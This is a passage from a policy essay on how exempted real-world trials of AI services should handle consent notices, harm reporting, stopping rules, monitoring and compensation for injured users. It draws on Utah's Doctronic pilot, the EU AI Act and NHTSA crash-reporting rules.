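The right to refuse is valuable even to someone who has read very little. A patient who feels uneasy about software can choose a doctor instead without being able to explain randomisation. Tam and colleagues found that participants understood their right to withdraw better than they understood the risks. But the right to refuse means little if refusing leaves patients without care. Bioethics Today makes this criticism of forms that patients must accept before they can be seen.

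Consent rules affect operators too. A company that has to tell patients what its system cannot detect must first find that out. The disclosure also creates a dated record, which an injured user can compare with what the company knew at the time. The company may cite the same record to argue that the user accepted the risk, so the Common Rule's ban on consent forms that waive legal rights is worth copying.

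None of this makes a dangerous trial acceptable. If most people will agree to give up a kidney in return for a social media account, their agreement can't show that a risk is reasonable. An ethics board or regulator still has to judge the risk first.

### A notice short enough to read

The evidence supports a short, plain notice that appears on the screen before the first use, describes the dangers of that particular service and tells people what to do about them. For the AI benefits adviser, it might read:

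> This is software on trial, not a human adviser. State law normally lets only accredited advisers do this work. The state has lifted that rule until 30 June to see whether the software is reliable.
>
> It can be wrong about what you can claim. You could lose months of payments or have to pay money back. It makes the most mistakes with people who are self-employed.
>
> If it says you can't claim, ask an adviser to check before you give up. The check is free and takes two days. If you lose money because of our mistake, we will repay it.
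>
> You can stop at any time, and your claim will not suffer.
>
> **Use the software** | **Talk to an adviser**

An average adult could read this notice in about half a minute. The two buttons should be the same size, and the user should receive a copy. The notice could link to a fuller account, but Emanuel and colleagues point out that people routinely ignore a full consent form when a summary comes with it. The notice itself should therefore include anything users need to protect themselves. In a trial of an AI prescriber, a notice like this would be the first page of the consent form, not a replacement for it.

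The next screen could ask, "What should you do if the software says you can't claim?" Anyone who answered wrongly would see the relevant sentence again before continuing.

The operator could then test the notice by randomly showing each user one of two versions and counting, for each version, how many of the users who were told they couldn't claim asked an adviser to check. This would be a low-risk A/B test of the kind Meyer defends, and it would measure what people do after seeing a warning rather than how they feel about it.

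## Monitoring harm, stopping a trial and compensating the injured

A patient who has read a clear warning may catch a mistake in their own prescription, but can't tell that the AI system has made the same mistake with forty other patients. Whether or not the patients gave informed consent, someone has to collect reports from all of them, and someone with authority over the trial has to act on those reports.

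### Who has to report harm, and how fast

The table compares six sets of reporting duties. The American crash rules cover automated vehicles in general, including those that need no exemption.

| Rules | What counts | Who tells whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US investigational device exemption (IDE) | Serious problems that the study plan did not foresee | Investigator tells the company and ethics board; company tells the FDA, all ethics boards and investigators | 10 working days for each step |
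| EU AI Act, real-world tests | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | Developer tells the national authority | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach |
| SANDBOX Act (bill) | Harm to a consumer's health and safety; physical damage to property; unfair or deceptive practices | Company tells the White House science office and the agency concerned | 72 hours after the incident |
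| Utah, Doctronic pilot | Complaints, and adverse health outcomes the company becomes aware of | Company tells the state's AI office | None for a single incident; general reports are monthly |
| Utah, newer pilots in which AI starts treatment | Severe adverse events, critical system failures, data breaches | Company tells state regulators | 24 hours |
| US automated vehicle crashes | Deaths, hospital treatment, collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, airbag deployments, tow-aways; also lesser crashes | Manufacturer or operator tells NHTSA | 5 days after notice; monthly for lesser crashes |

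The event that starts a reporting deadline matters more than the deadline's length. Suppose the AI adviser for tenants gives a woman the wrong date for her hearing on 1 March. She loses her home on the 20th, and the company first hears about it from her lawyer in June. The 72-hour deadline in the U.S. Senate bill runs from the incident, so it would have passed months before the company knew about the problem. Reporting in June would mean admitting it was late, which gives the company a reason to keep quiet. The loss of her home also might not be reportable under the bill's narrow definition of economic damage.

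The crash rules handle this better. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has notice as soon as it receives information about a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. The order also covers crashes in which the automated car made no contact but allegedly contributed to another vehicle's collision. A company that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

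Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes until the 2025 version of the order gave them five, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The order still requires a report only when there is a crash. Waymo said there was no collision when its cars drove into a construction closure in California. If so, the order would not have required a report of the failure that got the cars barred from freeways.

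The IDE rules are the most careful about causation. eCFR's *Part 812—Investigational Device Exemptions* covers serious harm "caused by, or associated with" the device, so the company can't wait for proof that the device caused the harm before reporting it. A known side effect also counts if it is more severe or more frequent than the study plan predicted, which gives the company a reason to write down before the trial how much harm it expects. eCFR's *§ 812.150 Reports* sets the ten-day reporting deadlines and requires an investigator who uses a device without informed consent to report it within five working days.

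The AI Act has the widest definition of a reportable incident. Mishcon de Reya's *Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions* reproduces Article 60, which applies the Act's general rules on serious incidents to tests. Those rules cover breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a hiring tool that illegally marked down women could trigger a report. But nobody could detect this from a single rejection. The developer would have to compare the tool's results for women and men, so the duty to report is weak unless developers are also required to check for such harm.

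Doctronic's contract has the same weakness. It covers adverse outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who renewed a prescription on its website for $4 and later ends up in hospital has no particular reason to tell the company.

### Monitoring committees and stopping rules

Medical researchers often rely on a *data monitoring committee*, a small group of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the product. The committee examines the results during the trial and recommends whether to continue. The company and the treating doctors usually don't see the results for each trial group, so that early trends can't influence them.

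The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why this is useful. In the 1980s, American doctors gave heart attack survivors encainide and flecainide to suppress irregular heartbeats that often precede sudden death. The trial compared the drugs with a placebo. By 1989, 56 of 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on the placebo, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial on the monitoring board's recommendation. Individual doctors had little chance of noticing the extra deaths, because some heart attack survivors die whatever they take. Doctors still use flecainide for other patients, and Doctronic's system could renew prescriptions for it until Utah removed it from the list.

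A *stopping rule* states in advance which results will end or pause a trial. People who have invested in a product can nearly always find an innocent explanation for a bad month, but this is harder if they agreed beforehand what a bad month would mean. A stopping rule can also limit false alarms from repeated checks. If a committee compares two equally safe groups using the usual 5 per cent threshold each time, its chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14 per cent after five checks and 19 per cent after ten. Committees therefore require stronger evidence at early checks, although many will accept weaker evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit.

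For the tenants' adviser, the rules might be:

- pause the service the same day if a tenant loses her home after following wrong advice about a deadline;
- admit no new users if lawyers who check 200 random conversations find a dangerous error in more than four;
- end the trial if the adviser's users lose by default more often than similar tenants without it, by a margin fixed in advance.

None of the rules in the table requires a monitoring committee for an ordinary trial, though the FDA requires one for emergency research without consent. The Doctronic pilot's closest equivalent was the five-member oversight board that Perrone described, which had no doctors on it.

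Stopping rules are more common. If a company running an IDE study concludes that part of it presents an unreasonable risk, it must stop that part within five working days, and no later than 15 working days after first hearing about the problem. The company makes this judgement itself, but it needs permission from the ethics board and the FDA to restart. Under the AI Act, a developer must reduce the danger immediately. If it can't, it must suspend the test until it has done so, or end it. The national authority can also intervene.

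Utah's newest AI pilots have the best stopping rule. If a severe adverse event occurs in a pilot where AI starts treatment, every decision immediately returns to a human doctor, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Patients keep the service while officials investigate, so officials can act on a warning without cutting patients off. Doctronic's contract has no automatic pause, although the office can end the agreement at any time.

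Utah also uses numerical thresholds to decide when a company may reduce human review. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion Health's psychiatric refill system to agree with doctors on more than 98 per cent of its first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. The acne pilot needs only 95 per cent, even though its system starts new treatment. However, two doctors must first approve every prescription, and the system may not miss a single "hard stop", such as pregnancy.

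The SANDBOX Act has the weakest rule. Its director could revoke a waiver only if a company broke its agreement, and would first have to give the company 30 days to fix the breach, a period that could be extended. The bill gives the director no express power to stop a trial that is hurting people if the company is complying with every term.

### How Utah's legal sandbox counted harm

Utah had experience of counting harm before it opened its AI programme. In 2020 the state's Supreme Court created a sandbox for legal services, which let non-lawyers own law firms and let some companies provide legal help through non-lawyers or software. Companies regularly reported how many services they had provided and what complaints they had received. The court's regulators looked for three kinds of harm: customers got a poor legal result, failed to use their legal rights because of ignorance or bad advice,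 or bought a service they didn't need.

The regulators reported roughly one harm-related complaint for every few thousand services. This rate is more useful than the number of complaints alone, because ten complaints are alarming after 100 services but much less so after 30,000.

But victims of the second kind of harm are badly placed to report it. A tenant who never learned that she had a defence won't know to complain that nobody told her about it. If the complaint rate were one in 3,000 and only one injured customer in 20 complained, the true rate of harm would be one in 150. Lawyers can find some of the unreported harm by reviewing a random sample of finished cases, and the Utah regulators used such reviews for some providers.

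### What it means when nobody has reported harm

About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy announced that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The office had received two monthly reports by then. Doctronic rated the cases in which doctors had disagreed with the system as no more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk.

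The number of cases in a trial limits how much an absence of harm can prove. If a system seriously harms a proportion *p* of its users, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5 per cent when *p* is approximately 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, a trial of that size would have produced at least one injury more than 95 per cent of the time.

So at that level of confidence, 250 cases without serious harm rule out only rates above 1.2 per cent. With 600 cases, slightly more than Doctronic's system completed by September, the limit is 0.5 per cent, or one patient in 200. A trial would need about 30,000 cases to rule out a rate of one in 10,000.

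All of these figures assume that the operator detects every injury. If it detects only some, the limit rises in proportion.

| Cases with no reported harm | Upper limit if every injury comes to light | If half do | If one in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 12% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.48% | 2.4% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

A trial that relies on users to report their own injuries may miss some of them. Some users never connect the injury with the software, and others switch to another service without saying why. People who have died or are seriously ill can't fill in a feedback form, so the most serious injuries tend to go unreported.

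An overall total can also hide a high rate of harm in one subgroup. If only 20 of 250 patients took blood thinners and none of them were harmed, that would rule out only harm rates above about 14 per cent for that group. Utah's decision to count each medication group separately reduces this problem. But a good record in the first phase shows only that the AI and a doctor are safe together, and is much weaker evidence that the AI is safe alone.

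A record of no reported harm can be a bad sign. In the main trial of apixaban, about 2 per cent of patients a year had a major bleed, even under specialist care. If an AI service renewed apixaban for 600 people for a year, about 12 would probably have a major bleed even if every renewal was correct. An operator that had heard of none should conclude that its monitoring doesn't work.

### What good monitoring would need

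Those expected bleeds are also why a trial needs a comparison group. If the service recorded 15 bleeds, that number alone would not show whether the software had caused the extra three. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) calls each of the state's agreements "a controlled test", but Doctronic's protocol compares the AI's decisions with doctors' opinions and does not compare its patients' health with that of similar patients elsewhere. Utah could have opened the service to its counties in random order and compared those that had it with those still waiting. Nobody would have lost an existing service, and the state would have learned whether the new one led more people to keep taking their medicine.

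Someone also has to contact the users. A text message after 30 days could ask whether they had been to hospital, stopped taking the medicine or heard from a doctor that it was wrong for them. Staff would then need to follow up with those who didn't reply. The protocol in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic schedules customer satisfaction surveys only for the final phase, when doctors check the fewest cases. It promises a yearly review of clinical outcomes but doesn't explain how the company will learn of them.

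Hospital, pharmacy and death records would reveal much of what patients don't report. In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the AI needed a patient's earlier records to decide on a renewal, but monitoring requires records from after that decision. Patients can grant access to each separately, so someone who doesn't want to connect records before getting a refill might still let an independent evaluator check them six months later.

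Doctronic also uses an AI model to review every patient conversation for safety problems. This is cheap and covers far more conversations than doctors could read, but the model may miss the same problems as the system it checks, and Doctronic controls both. Outsiders should therefore review a random sample that they choose themselves, including decisions that nobody has questioned. In Utah's newer pilots, independent auditors and academic organisations examine decision logs and try to defeat the safeguards.

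Publication lets people outside the programme find patterns that officials have missed. In May 2026 NHTSA described its crash reports as "a primary source of information" about possible defects in automated driving, and it makes most of their contents public. But companies may ask it to withhold three items, including the written account of what happened. Consumer Reports objected in *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) that researchers and the public need those accounts to understand how a crash occurred. The objection is right, because a table can record that a car hit a cyclist at 20 miles an hour but omit that the car's software mistook her for a shadow. An account of how someone was hurt usually isn't worth protecting as a trade secret, though a software version may be.

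Finally, the people affected need to be told. Under the IDE rules, the FDA must give patients, on request, a copy of any adverse-effect report about their own use of a device. Doctronic's agreement contains no equivalent for a patient whose renewal two reviewers later judge unsafe. Utah says the company's doctors will follow up with patients "as needed", which lets the company decide who needs it. A patient still taking the tablets should get a phone call the same day.

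### Paying people who are hurt

Every programme in the table leaves injured people some right to sue, but that right is less useful than it sounds. The SANDBOX Act protects consumers' existing claims but doesn't mention those of bystanders, though most of these would rest on state negligence law, which the bill couldn't change. The AI Act makes the developer liable under existing EU and national law for damage during a test, so in many cases the injured person may still have to prove fault.

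From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive will make it easier for people injured by finished products to claim compensation, because manufacturers will be liable for certain harm from defective software without proof of fault. A developer might argue that the directive does not cover a system still under test, because it has not yet been placed on the market. If a court agreed, people injured in a trial would have a weaker claim than people injured by the finished product, even though the trial version is less proven.

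Terms of service can reduce the value of a claim further, as Doctronic's $200 cap on damages would have done. Utah now forbids participating companies to broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, but a clause that sends disputes to private arbitration isn't a disclaimer. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a court case, but it is usually confidential. Thirty patients with the same injury might each think they were the only one, and regulators would lose a common way to spot a pattern. An exempted trial exists partly to produce public evidence, so regulators should ban arbitration clauses or at least require companies to report every claim.

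People who win a claim are compensated only if the company or its insurer can pay. Utah lets companies insure themselves instead of buying cover, but a start-up that does so can pay claims only from the money it has. Many professional policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If a company failed a year after its trial, a patient whose injury came to light later could find neither a defendant nor an insurer. Regulators can prevent this by requiring cover that continues for several years after the last person uses the system.

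In all these cases, the injured person still has to show who was to blame, which is hard when the system followed an approved protocol and nobody was obviously careless. Some countries avoid this problem in medical trials. German law requires the sponsor of a drug trial to buy insurance that pays even if nobody is legally at fault, with cover of at least €500,000 for a death or permanent disability. New Zealand's public accident scheme also pays without proof of fault, but it excludes trials run mainly for a manufacturer's benefit, on the reasonable view that the company should pay for those. The United States has no general scheme. The Common Rule requires researchers in riskier studies to say whether they will compensate people for injuries, but it does not require them to provide compensation.

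JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* notes that Utah's statute lists restitution to users among the possible terms of an agreement. The state could therefore require no-fault payments without a new law, but it didn't use that power in its agreement with Doctronic. The agreement does require the company to protect the state's AI office and licensing division, which approved the risk, from any claims and losses. Patients have no similar promise of reimbursement.

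Even a no-fault scheme has to decide whether the trial caused an injury. A patient who bleeds while taking apixaban may have bled anyway, and an insurer can fairly ask why it should pay. America's compensation programme for vaccine injuries presumes that a vaccine caused certain listed conditions if they appear within a set time. An AI trial could similarly presume that the system caused an injury if reviewers find that it broke its own protocol.

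A single trial may also be too small to fund such a scheme. The vaccine programme relies on a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents. A 75-cent charge on each of 20,000 prescription renewals would raise $15,000, and one hospital stay for serious bleeding could use all of it. A sandbox would need to pool money from many trials or require each company to buy insurance.

### Whether monitoring can replace consent

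Some supporters of exempted trials argue from the evidence on how few people read consent forms that operators should spend less on forms and more on finding and fixing mistakes. This is persuasive for low-risk services. A city that tests a parking chatbot would do more good by checking 200 of the chatbot's answers every week than by making each driver read a page about the trial. Driverless cars pose more serious risks, but the operator can't ask pedestrians for consent in advance, so protecting them depends mostly on strict monitoring and a readiness to stop the trial.

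The argument is much weaker for a trial that can seriously hurt people who could have been asked for consent. Suppose an operator stops the trial as soon as it learns of one serious injury. One person is hurt if it detects every injury, but if it detects only one in ten, an average of ten people are hurt by the time it learns of one, and more if reports arrive slowly. Monitoring protects the people who would have come next, but those already injured might have refused to take part if they had known the risk, and compensation doesn't restore that choice.

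Consent lets people decide whether to accept a risk, but what they can learn about that risk depends on how well the operator has measured it. People have little reason to rely on a consent form's claim that "serious errors are rare" if nobody has followed up the first thousand users.

It is also difficult to monitor people closely without their cooperation. An evaluator usually needs permission to read a patient's hospital records, and a message asking about side effects will puzzle someone who doesn't know they are in a trial. Patients who have been told about the trial and which symptoms to watch for can report problems that no database would show, such as a dizzy spell that never led to a doctor's appointment.
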